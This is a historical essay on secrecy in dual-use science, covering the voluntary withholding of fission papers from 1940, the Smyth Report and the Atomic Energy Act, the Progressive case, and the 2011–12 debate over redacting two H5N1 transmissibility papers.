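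In 1939, a Columbia physicist who withheld a result could expect to lose credit for it to the group in Paris. By June 1940, the French, British and German groups had all stopped publishing, and German troops were pursuing what was left of the French army. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where McMillan and Abelson worked, wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any procedure for withholding papers six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis".

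Breit remembered that some people were still sceptical of the procedure. Nobody had official clearance, so he and his colleagues decided for themselves whom to trust. He had trouble over the physicist Hans Bethe because someone in a high position feared that Bethe was unreliable. Weart describes the system as run entirely by physicists without government participation. The committee's authority did come from physicists alone, but one of its members, Briggs, was a government official who chaired the government's uranium committee.

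Weart writes that within a few weeks Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement very successful in preventing publication and congratulates scientists on their complete cooperation. The committee still existed in name in June 1945, but it had long had almost nothing to review, because most American physicists had joined war projects, where the government controlled what they could publish. Voluntary censorship was therefore tested mainly in the first year or two, when the field was small and nearly everyone involved knew each other.

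### Publication in 1946

The Berkeley group changed its approach to publication after 1940. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg and his colleagues sent the Physical Review letters reporting that they had made element 94, plutonium, but then withheld them from publication. These letters were more informative than Turner's, in which he had only predicted the element.

Breit had promised to publish the withheld papers, and Tate became responsible for doing so. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) reconstructs the events from a folder of letters. On 5 March 1946 Tate told Edward Condon, the president of the American Physical Society, that he was sending 18 withheld letters and articles to be printed, and offered him the chance to stop it. Condon agreed that further delay would only interfere with research, but he worried about "spy scare hysteria"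 and wanted Tate to check first.

Tate then wrote to Richard Tolman, who had just stepped down as chairman of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tate thought the Smyth Report had already indicated everything in the letters, and warned that it might be too late to stop them. Tolman replied that an article belonged to its author, and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone. He still advised Tate to consult someone, partly because an article might breach the Espionage Act and a few items might need to be removed. It is not clear whether Tate took the advice. Many of the papers, including those on plutonium, appeared in the April 1946 issue.

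Each of the plutonium papers had a footnote giving the date the journal received it and explaining that its authors had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the five-year delay evidently did not deprive them of recognition. Kowarski fared worse, because his equation lost its connection with his name. But Seaborg and McMillan's discovery was world-famous by 1946, and scientists who withheld more ordinary papers may have gained less from late publication.

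### Whether secrecy about carbon misled Germany

Weart thinks that publishing the withheld carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water as a moderator instead, but they never had enough of it. Their supply came from Norway, and Allied bombing and commando raids repeatedly disrupted it, according to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes.

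The claim rests on an experiment that Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen carried out in January 1941. They put a source of neutrons inside a sphere of graphite from Siemens, the purest that German industry made in quantity, and measured the diffusion length, which indicates how far neutrons travel before the graphite absorbs them. They then calculated the absorption cross section from

absorption = 1 / (3 × N² × s × L²),

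where N is the number of carbon atoms in a given volume, s is the cross section for scattering (how often neutrons bounce off carbon) and L is the diffusion length. With L at about 36 centimetres and s at 4 barns, they got 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. They burned some of it, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and attributed the remaining 7.5 to carbon itself. Another German physicist, Karl-Heinz Höcker, had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure was above 7.8. The uncertainty in Bothe's result was about one millibarn either way, and he concluded that carbon was unsuitable.

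After the war Heisenberg blamed Bothe for the German failure with graphite, and suggested that air between the blocks had spoiled the experiment. Park and colleagues recalculated the experiment and found that the air made no appreciable difference. Bothe's value for s was too low, which made his figure for absorption about a fifth too high, but Fermi used nearly the same wrong value. Bothe also missed the boron in his graphite. Boron absorbs neutrons so strongly that a few parts per million matter, and much of it escapes as a gas when graphite burns, so it was missing from the ash. Fermi met the same puzzle within two weeks of Bothe. Szilard guessed that boron was escaping, but the graphite manufacturer's physicist thought the loss would be small.

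Park and colleagues argue that the real difference lay in the graphite. They corrected the wartime measurements with modern data:

| Material | Absorption as measured in the war (millibarns) | Corrected (millibarns) |
|---|---|---|
| German graphite from Siemens | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Ordinary American graphite from National Carbon | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| American graphite from Speer, made with purer coke | 5.5 | 4.5 |
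| Purified graphite for the first reactor | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 |

The German graphite was worse than anything Fermi seriously considered. American manufacturers made theirs from petroleum coke, a residue of oil refining. In the winter of 1941–42, physicists learned that the Speer company had found an unusually pure supply in Pennsylvania. A test with this graphite in May 1942 reached a k of 0.995, just short of the 1 needed for a self-sustaining chain reaction. The government then gave the work the highest wartime priority, National Carbon raised its furnace temperature from about 2,400 to 3,000 degrees, and Fermi's reactor ran that December. Siemens had also used American petroleum coke, but its imports stopped in January 1940.

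German physicists also found out about the boron without American help. Wilhelm Hanle measured about seven parts per million in the Siemens graphite in April 1941. In its February 1942 review of the whole project, the army acknowledged the impurity but judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. Heating did not remove boron, and even the steel industry could not get enough coke. The army wanted only work that would produce something useful in the foreseeable future, so it passed the project to a civilian ministry. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Gottstein, 2016), which is sympathetic to Heisenberg, also attributes the end of the bomb effort to its enormous industrial cost and the years it would take.

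The figure Fermi kept secret was also less reliable than it looked. Park and colleagues think he got 3.0 millibarns from ordinary commercial graphite only because of experimental errors, and when physicists repeated the measurement in 1942 they got 4.9. The first figure happened to be close to the true value for pure carbon, but nobody could yet buy graphite that pure. In February 1941 Szilard himself thought beryllium and heavy water looked more promising. The Americans had withheld an encouraging result about graphite, but they did not know until 1942 that it would work.

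A weaker version of Weart's argument still holds. Heisenberg had predicted 3 millibarns for carbon on theoretical grounds, and Bothe set out to check that figure. If Fermi had published the same figure in 1940, Bothe would have had a strong reason to suspect his graphite rather than Heisenberg's prediction. German physicists might then have asked for purer material a year before the army's review, when they had a better chance of getting it. The army might also have ranked the project differently if graphite had looked more promising. But the Germans would still have needed a source of low-boron coke, and the Americans found theirs partly by luck. On this evidence, secrecy about carbon probably deprived Germany of one chance to change course, but shortages and priorities seem the better explanation for its failure.

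The secrecy also did harm. Weart notes that the British, following the French, regarded carbon as an unlikely choice, and that the American measurement could have changed their minds. German secrecy may have done similar harm. Bothe apparently never learned directly of Hanle's boron results, which explained part of his own.

### Silence as a signal

When scientists stop publishing in a busy field, readers may guess why. The best-known example is Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. He was serving in the Soviet air force in 1942 when, according to the Linda Hall Library, an American science library, he searched the journals and found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin,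 urging him to start a Soviet programme. Scientific Russia, a Russian science site, gives much the same account.

Anyone who followed American science could have noticed the change. TIME reported in 1942 that there was "less & less scientific news", that technical journals were as much as 50 per cent thinner, and that exploration of the atom had stopped. In another wartime item, TIME reported that the National Academy had announced voluntary censorship of scientific publications and that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret. Breit had kept the word uranium out of his subcommittee's name, but this did little to hide the subject's disappearance from the Physical Review.

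Ball argues from this that the silence clearly revealed American intentions and so partly defeated the purpose of the secrecy. The committee might have drawn less attention by steadily letting harmless fission papers through. It did pass some, but there were soon few left to pass, because the physicists who would have written them had gone into war work. Mobilisation would probably have left a conspicuous gap even without censorship.

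It is harder to show that Flerov's discovery changed anything. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography, does not mention the missing articles. It describes a 1942 letter from Flerov to Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the Soviet project, that included pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin and warned that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw that letter.

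Soviet physicists had reasons other than the missing articles to think that a bomb might be possible. Flerov, Kurchatov and two colleagues had proposed research on a uranium chain reaction to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1940. Maslov (1941) wrote in February of that year, in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, that recent papers, most of them published abroad, suggested that a chain reaction in uranium-235 was feasible. The missing articles showed only that other countries were taking the idea seriously, which mattered because the Soviet programme had stalled after the German invasion.

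Soviet spies supplied more reliable news of the Western project than the journals did. According to an archive's summary of a later letter from Kurchatov to Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, Stalin began a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, prodded by his own scientists and by intelligence reports on the secret British and American project. Scientific Russia connects Flerov's recall from the front in 1943 with intelligence that confirmed the Western work. Flerov could infer from the journals that a project probably existed, but an agent could confirm it and might also learn how it was being done. The journals' silence may have made Soviet scientists more insistent, but the intelligence reports probably counted for more with Stalin.

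## The Smyth Report of 1945 and the law of atomic secrecy

On 11 August 1945, two days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US Army gave journalists a book-length history of the atomic bomb project, whose existence it had kept secret until that week. Henry DeWolf Smyth, the Princeton physicist who wrote it, explained the physics behind the bomb and described the routes the project had taken to make its explosive material. He left out most of the engineering and almost everything about the weapon itself. In August 1946 Congress made nearly all other information on atomic energy secret by law, giving the government control over what physicists could publish, which the physicists on Breit's committee had decided in 1940.

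### How the army decided what to include

Smyth began work on the report in March 1944. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"*, which he wrote in 1962, he recalled that throughout its preparation nobody knew whether it would ever appear. He first wrote a full account, including material he expected to have to remove, and made cuts once officials had decided what was secret. Richard Tolman, a scientific adviser to the project's head, General Leslie Groves, then checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph.

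Smyth and Tolman drew up written rules, which Arvin Quist quotes in *Security Classification of Information*. A piece of information first had to be useful. Either readers needed it for a reasonable understanding of the project, or it was of true scientific interest and likely to help scientists in the United States. It also had to meet at least one of four conditions:

- competent scientists generally knew it already;
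- they could deduce or guess it from what they knew, combined with the news that the project had succeeded;
- it had no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs;
- fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

The rules excluded all information on the actual construction of a bomb. Quist's summary makes them sound stricter than they were. He groups the four conditions into two pairs and requires one condition from each, but the rules join the pairs with "or".

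The second condition recognized that once the world knew the bomb worked, other physicists could infer something about how, so withholding those inferences would achieve little. The fourth condition limited the lead time the army would give up. Smyth could publish a fact that would save a rival up to a year's work by fifteen people, but the limit applied to each fact separately, so twenty facts at the limit could save a rival three hundred person-years. Editors had faced the same problem with the fission papers of 1940.

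The finished report had chapters on the physics, the project's organisation, the production of plutonium and the separation of uranium-235. Wellerstein (2012), in *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*, quotes a letter of April 1945 in which Smyth listed what had to be cut, including all discussion of ordnance, the work on the weapon itself. Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, arguing that an average scientist could hardly repeat that work without materials he could not get. Smyth gave two paragraphs to Hanford, the plutonium production site, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. His history of Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory, more or less stopped at April 1943.

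A reader could not easily tell where the gaps were. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, gives the example of the chapter on gaseous diffusion, a way of separating uranium, which would look detailed to an untrained eye but covered only the basic principles and gave almost no idea of the practical problems. He calls the resulting emphasis on physics misleading. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, rejects the stronger charge that the report was misinformation. Smyth had warned readers in his preface that secrecy had affected the content and emphasis, although he did not say where.

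### Why the government published it

Smyth argued in his preface that "the ultimate responsibility for our nation's policy rests on its citizens", who could exercise it wisely only if they were informed. He did not expect the average citizen to follow the physics, so he wrote for engineers and scientists, who could explain the bomb's potential to everyone else. According to the Department of Energy, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime research, had already told the Secretary of War in September 1944 that some public release would be essential once the bomb was used.

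Groves had a different reason. About half a million people had worked on the project, and he expected them to start talking. In his foreword he said that the book held all the scientific information that could safely be released, and that anyone who disclosed more faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. An employee could therefore use the book to check what he was allowed to discuss. Wellerstein, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, later wrote that "disclosure could be a form of control as well". Groves had learned at Hanford that a total ban on press coverage only made local reporters investigate, and that a limited story usually satisfied them.

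Groves also asked Smyth to include more names. He feared that scientists and contractors who felt overlooked would give away secrets by seeking credit after the war. He offered them immediate credit to keep them quiet, whereas Breit had offered physicists delayed credit. This worked unevenly because the report's rules favoured basic physics, even though in August 1944 the physics divisions made up about 20 per cent of the staff at Los Alamos, compared with 22 per cent for chemistry and 28 per cent for engineering and ordnance. Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists for years. Wellerstein attributes the imbalance partly to security and partly to the physicists who ran the project, who thought their own field the most important.

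The decision to publish was still contentious. The British were reluctant but agreed under pressure. On 9 August President Truman heard arguments from both sides at the White House. Bush recalled that Truman stared at the ceiling, said he regretted having to make such decisions, and ordered the release.

Smyth thought events had vindicated both groups of supporters. The official account had helped prevent unofficial releases, and he found it hard to see how Americans could have debated civilian control of atomic energy in 1945 and 1946 with less information. Outside scientists also used the book. According to a letter in Princeton Alumni Weekly, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had not worked on the bomb held seminars to work out the physics behind Smyth's account. They submitted their own book for publication in 1946, but security concerns delayed it until 1948, and they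 were persuaded to drop one especially sensitive topic.

### What the Soviet project gained

Szilard complained that the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel" (quoted in Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011, *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race*). Wellerstein thinks Szilard used the objection mainly to criticise Groves, but it was reasonable. Although the army had withheld the details, a rival that knew which routes had worked could avoid wasting years on those that had not, and would work out the details in time.

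Soviet officials valued the book, translated it and distributed it widely. The historian Michael Gordin said at the Carnegie Council (2010) that Soviet scientists and engineers could learn from open American sources how many plants they needed, the basic order of the processes, and what factory workers had to know. They also studied the book closely. After the first printing, somebody in the American project deleted a sentence saying that an unforeseen effect had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. In 1948 the physicist Arnold Kramish found that sentence, word for word, in the Russian translation, which otherwise followed the later edition. Anyone who compared the two American editions could have seen that the Americans regretted publishing it.

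Soviet spies had meanwhile collected about a thousand pages of highly relevant documents, mainly from Los Alamos. Gordin considers the espionage important, but less important than people tend to think. The documents were incomplete and often out of date, and Lavrenti Beria, who ran both the project and the secret police, suspected that some were planted. He had every document checked repeatedly and let only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies see them. The Smyth Report was already public, so everyone else could read it. It was useful for organising an industry, while the spies' documents were useful for designing the weapon, about which Smyth had written almost nothing.

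David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the Soviet project, gives the intelligence more weight. In *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018), he explained that the first Soviet bomb followed the American plutonium design because the scientists were under pressure to finish quickly. He thinks they could have built a bomb without the spies, though more slowly. Neither historian estimates how much time the Smyth Report saved. Barton Bernstein, a contributor to the symposium by Schweber and colleagues, thinks its exact effect is still unclear because so much of the Soviet record remains closed.

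The evidence that the Smyth Report helped the Soviet Union choose a route to the bomb is weaker than Szilard's objection suggests. The report described several routes that had worked, and Holloway says that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued all of them. The Soviet Union built a plutonium bomb first largely because its uranium plants had problems and produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Its first plutonium production reactor also had problems and had to close for a year. The report described both kinds of plant in principle but left out most of the engineering, so the omissions may well have delayed Soviet engineers. It probably helped them more in planning the whole effort than in choosing between routes.

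### Whether feasibility was the main secret

Smyth thought that the army had given away the most important information before his report appeared. He wrote that physicists everywhere had known the basic principles by 1940, but not whether anyone could turn them into a practical weapon. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that it could be done, and he called this "the great disclosure". Quist similarly counts Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information, Nagasaki as the second, because it revealed that plutonium worked too, and the Smyth Report as only the third. Norbert Wiener had made the same argument in 1950.

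The Soviet project is the best test of this claim, and it supports a narrower version. A British report concluding that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941, but nobody acted on it. German troops were approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, read the report about a year later, well before Hiroshima, and concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought.

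Stalin and Beria were much harder to convince. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's 1995 summary of Holloway's book, Soviet leaders were well informed about the American project by 1945 but felt no urgency, even when the first test was imminent. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. According to Physics Today, the directive Stalin signed on 20 August, two weeks after Hiroshima, gave the bomb top national priority. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people.

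Proof that a bomb was feasible therefore seems to have mainly influenced the people who controlled the money. Stalin had good secret reports that a bomb was possible, but the destruction of a city was far more persuasive. Hiroshima also showed him how powerful the weapon was and that the United States would use it, and the end of the war freed people and materials, so learning that a bomb would work can't fully explain the sudden expansion of the Soviet program.

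Knowing that a bomb was possible removed the risk of spending a fortune on something that might never work, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium and build the plants. In August 1945 its leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium, and judging by Holloway's figures, about half of those 600,000 people were prospecting for it or mining it. Kurchatov first promised a bomb for 1947 and delivered one in August 1949, four years after Stalin's directive. Gordin puts the American effort at three and a half years. The Soviet effort took slightly longer even with the Smyth Report, the spies' documents and the knowledge that a bomb was possible, although the war had devastated the country.

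American forecasts of Soviet progress depended on what each forecaster thought was hard. Groves, an engineer, predicted twenty years, partly because he believed he had secured 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. Many physicists expected about five years, because they knew how good their Soviet colleagues were and thought the engineering was minor. The physicists were much closer on the date, but Soviet difficulties with plants and ore suggest that Groves was right about what was hard. His mistake was to assume that few uranium deposits remained to be found, and Soviet prospectors soon found large ones in eastern Germany.

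Smyth concluded that neither his report nor the spies had mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success. He had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but he offered fair evidence for it. As of 1962, he wrote, the United States had released no official information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union had built one very quickly.

### How atomic secrecy became law

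In November 1945 Groves asked Tolman for a policy on what else to release. Tolman's committee of seven scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, did not believe that concealing scientific information could strengthen national security in the long term. They accepted that there were probably good reasons for close control if war was likely within five or ten years, but thought that such control would weaken the country disastrously after perhaps twenty. They did not think information should be released just because it could not be kept secret. The senior reviewers who applied the policy told Groves more bluntly in August 1946 that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information".

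By then Congress had chosen broader secrecy. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left basic science free and restricted only related technical information, but Quist recounts that legislators found it hard to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic espionage in early 1946 also strengthened the case for tight control. The Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 1 August 1946, covered both kinds of information.

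The Act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. The new civilian Atomic Energy Commission could remove data from the category only if it determined that publication would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist calls this a severe test, because almost any technical publication might help an adversary in some way.

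Most government secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, whoever they are, so specialists call it "born classified". A private citizen may discover Restricted Data without breaking the law, but may not communicate it to anyone who lacks authorisation. Quist notes that someone without a security clearance could in theory be barred from possessing their own discovery. The Act kept information secret unless the Commission had a reason to release it, reversing the practice of Breit's committee, which had needed a reason to hold a paper back.

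Publishers and companies at first complied without going to court. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut several sentences from an article by the physicist Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, at the Commission's request, four companies stopped private research on centrifuges for enriching uranium.

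Congress relaxed the rules in 1954, mainly so that industry could build nuclear power stations. The Commission could now release data if doing so posed no "undue risk", and it released a great deal. Some of this material later gave other countries more help towards nuclear weapons than officials had expected. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 added to concern about this, and in 1981 Congress gave the government power to restrict some of the information it had already declassified. This episode is probably the best evidence in the American record that withholding technical detail has some value, although Quist does not say which countries used the material or how much time it saved them.

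### The Progressive case

In 1979 the political magazine *The Progressive* prepared to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland was a journalist and activist with little training in physics. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), he put the article together by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia entries, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped to invent the weapon. No single source gave him the secret, but he worked out the central idea well enough to alarm the government.

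The government won a preliminary injunction against the magazine in federal court. Under the Act, it did not matter that Morland had never held a clearance or that he had used open sources. Then essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, and the government dropped the case. Quist describes the case as the only time the government has gone to court over Restricted Data against a private party that refused to comply. Because the case ended early, no higher court ruled on whether the government may ban citizens from publishing secrets they have worked out independently.

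Suing probably made matters worse for the government. Readers would otherwise have had to decide for themselves whether an amateur's drawings were right, but the lawsuit gave them a strong reason to think they were. The law also gave officials no way to stop other people from repeating Morland's work, and the injunction no longer protected anything once somebody else had published.

The case is weaker evidence that outsiders can rediscover a dangerous method unaided, because Morland knew that hydrogen bombs worked and could question people who had built them. He also had only an idea, without any of the materials, plants or engineering that had occupied hundreds of thousands of people in the Soviet Union.

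The government kept the law but became more careful in applying it to private work. Since 1998 its regulations have allowed only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy secretary to designate privately produced information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. A secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

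## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. Under a US presidential directive of 1985, scientists may publish fundamental research freely unless the government classifies it, and *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* points out that there is no option between the two. In December 2011 a government advisory board tried to create one by asking the journals Science and Nature to print the conclusions of two bird flu papers without the methods. Its members called the recommendation unprecedented for the life sciences. The board reversed itself in March 2012, partly because nobody had found a way to get the methods to the scientists who needed them.

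### The first recommendation

H5N1, the influenza virus in both papers, mostly infects birds. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that about 600 people had caught it by the spring of 2012 and more than half had died. It very rarely passed between people, and virologists did not know whether it could evolve to do so easily. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Fouchier sent his paper to Science, and Kawaoka sent his to Nature.

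The journals' editors and reviewers recognised that someone might misuse the work. The US government then consulted the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts it had created after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The board could advise but could not block publication.

NIH announced on 20 December 2011 that the board had advised the journals to print the general conclusions but omit the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board also recommended that the authors say more about the public health benefits and their safety precautions. The government promised to set up a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, the editors of both journals said they would decide whether to cut the papers once they knew how this access system would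 work.

The board's members, who had agreed unanimously, explained their reasoning in *Science* in January. They thought the result was very valuable as a warning, because until then nobody had known whether H5N1 could acquire the ability to spread between mammals, and governments could now prepare. But they feared that the details would help "some person, organization, or government" make a similar virus, and they judged the possible harm to be unusually large. They believed that publishing the result alone would keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the risk. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints their article with the other official statements.

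The board's members compared their situation to that of the nuclear physicists of the 1940s, but partial disclosure suited the flu papers better than the fission research of 1939. The fission result was itself dangerous, whereas health officials needed the flu result, and the danger lay mainly in the particular mutations and how the two groups had obtained them. Publishing the result would still show anyone who had doubted it that H5N1 could become transmissible. The board accepted this, and NIH disclosed the main finding in a press statement before either paper appeared. After that, the dispute was only about the methods.

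### The path to full publication

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day halt to experiments of this kind, so that governments and scientists could discuss them. The moratorium lasted about a year, until 40 leading flu researchers declared it over, according to *NIH panel supports stronger safeguards for H5N1 research*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The moratorium covered new experiments and did not settle what to do with the two papers.

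The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on the papers in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The 22 participants included people directly involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security, and agreed that redaction was not viable in this case. They preferred full publication on public health grounds, but wanted a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of its safety first. They added that the world might need a system for restricted access in future.

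The authors then revised their manuscripts to clarify some points and add data. The board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider the new versions, along with unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. According to the board's report on the meeting, *Findings and Recommendations* (NSABB, 2012), members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's after some further scientific clarification.

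The majority and minority disagreed about what Fouchier had made. The majority thought that neither paper described a virus that was both highly pathogenic (likely to cause severe disease) and able to spread between ferrets through the air, and they said that Fouchier should not add any information that would let someone build one. The minority thought his paper already contained that information. They believed his modified viruses were about as pathogenic as the natural strain, and that the paper would enable misuse in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because his group had worked with less virulent strains. According to the WHO report, neither study was designed to measure the viruses' pathogenicity, so the data could not easily settle the disagreement.

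CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said the board had "kicked the can down the road" on the wider policy questions. NIH also denied a charge that it had slanted the agenda of the board's meeting.

Francis Collins, the director of NIH, announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, with a risk assessment from outside the US government. Government Executive's *One of two nearly censored bird flu papers published* (2012) quotes the assessor's view that "an exceptionally competent laboratory" could use the paper as a foundation for developing a pandemic strain. Science published Fouchier's paper on 21 June. The Associated Press (2012) reported that the revisions mostly concerned matters such as the findings' importance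 for public health and left the experimental details alone, so the board had changed its mind about largely the same method.

### Why redaction failed in practice

The board had recommended redaction on the understanding that the government could share the details selectively. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said in December that this was possible, but by March they said it was impossible for "various legal and security" reasons. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012), which carries the interview, says that the board then had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Another member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and "no agency was willing to take it on".

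The first difficulty was deciding who should receive the withheld details. Laboratories that monitor flu are spread across many countries, and the WHO participants could not quickly settle who would set the criteria for access, who would enforce them, or how hundreds of recipients could keep a secret. A researcher named Steinbruner told Scientific American that he and his collaborators had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier, and had realised then that the government would need a system for controlling access.

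Export control laws made matters worse. They restrict sending abroad anything, including information, that could help to make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if the researchers share it openly. When Fouchier and Kawaoka reluctantly agreed to limit access, they lost the exemption, and both American and Dutch controls took effect. For the March meeting, the organisers needed export licences from both governments before foreign experts could read the revised papers, and the experts had to return their copies. After the United States lifted its controls, the Dutch government kept its own. Fouchier told NPR that he could not submit his revised paper to Science until the Dutch government reviewed the matter. Malakoff (2013), in *Hey, You've Got to Hide Your Work Away*, writes that the Dutch government made the researchers get an export permit first, a precedent that worried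 some scientists. The two groups would have faced fewer restrictions if they had refused to redact anything, which gives other researchers a reason to refuse.

US freedom of information law was another obstacle. It requires federal agencies to release records to anyone who requests them unless an exemption applies, so an agency that held the withheld pages could not simply promise to keep them secret. Classifying the pages would have blocked such requests, but this was impractical because the two groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories.

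By March, many people had also read the full papers, including editors, peer reviewers, board members, government officials and the participants in Geneva. The WHO participants doubted that the omitted details would stay secret. The two research teams had used standard techniques, and some participants thought that knowledgeable scientists could easily work out what was missing. If so, redaction would have given little protection against the exceptionally competent laboratories that Nature's assessor worried about. Less skilled groups would have found it harder to fill the gaps, but they would also have struggled to use the complete papers. The board's original concern was still partly valid, because even a competent laboratory would have needed time to find the mutations that the full papers listed.

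It is hard to tell how much these obstacles influenced the vote. Imperiale called them a major factor, but in its report the board gave more weight to the new data and revised manuscripts. The obstacles certainly changed the minority's options. In December its members could have supported publishing the conclusions alone, but in March they had to oppose publishing Fouchier's paper at all.

### Whether the methods helped health officials

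The majority argued that laboratories could use the details to monitor H5N1 in nature. If they knew which mutations had made the virus transmissible in ferrets, they could look for the same mutations in samples from birds, people and other mammals, and judge which circulating strains were most threatening. This might also help governments decide which vaccines to develop and stockpile. The majority conceded that more research was needed to confirm these benefits.

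The board also feared that if the United States withheld useful findings, countries where H5N1 circulates would become less willing to cooperate. Those countries supply the samples that flu researchers elsewhere rely on. In 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, WHO's members had agreed to share such viruses in return for a share of the benefits.

The minority replied that viruses in nature might not evolve as they had in the laboratory, so watching for the published mutations could distract officials from the ones that mattered. They also thought existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible virus before it spread, even with a good list of mutations. They thought disclosure might do some good eventually, but probably not soon, and they expected the risk of misuse to begin immediately.

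The WHO report contains some evidence for the minority's first point, although its participants favoured publication. The two groups had made the virus transmissible through different sets of mutations, so there may well be other sets, which a laboratory checking only for the known mutations would miss. The known mutations could still be useful as one warning sign among several. The scientific dispute continued after the decision. In December 2013, 56 scientists wrote to the European Commission to challenge claims that such experiments could help to predict how viruses evolve or lead to better vaccines, according to CIDRAP's *Biosecurity experts laud withholding of data on new toxin*.

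The minority seems to have had the better argument about near-term surveillance, but the majority's concern about cooperation did not depend on whether the mutations proved useful. Neither side could show how likely misuse was. The US government's new policy on dual-use research, issued on the day the board met in March, required funding agencies to weigh the risks and benefits of certain experiments with 15 dangerous agents and toxins. However, *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* notes that the policy did not explain how to quantify either.

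The policy moved the review to an earlier stage. The board had complained that the manuscript stage was the worst time to identify a problem, and agencies now had to look for dangerous experiments in proposals and progress reports. If they could not reduce the risks in other ways, they could classify the research, stop funding it or ask researchers to redact their papers. A footnote warned that restricting publication might trigger export controls, so redacting a paper could raise the same legal problem again.

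### The botulinum toxin sequence

Authors who wanted to withhold a method had sometimes been unable to publish. Malakoff cites a 2008 study of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to American Society for Microbiology journals over five years. Six raised dual-use concerns, and two went unpublished because their authors wanted to leave out details of their methods. In *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013) wrote that they knew of no life science journal that had redacted a paper for security reasons before the Journal of Infectious Diseases did so that year.

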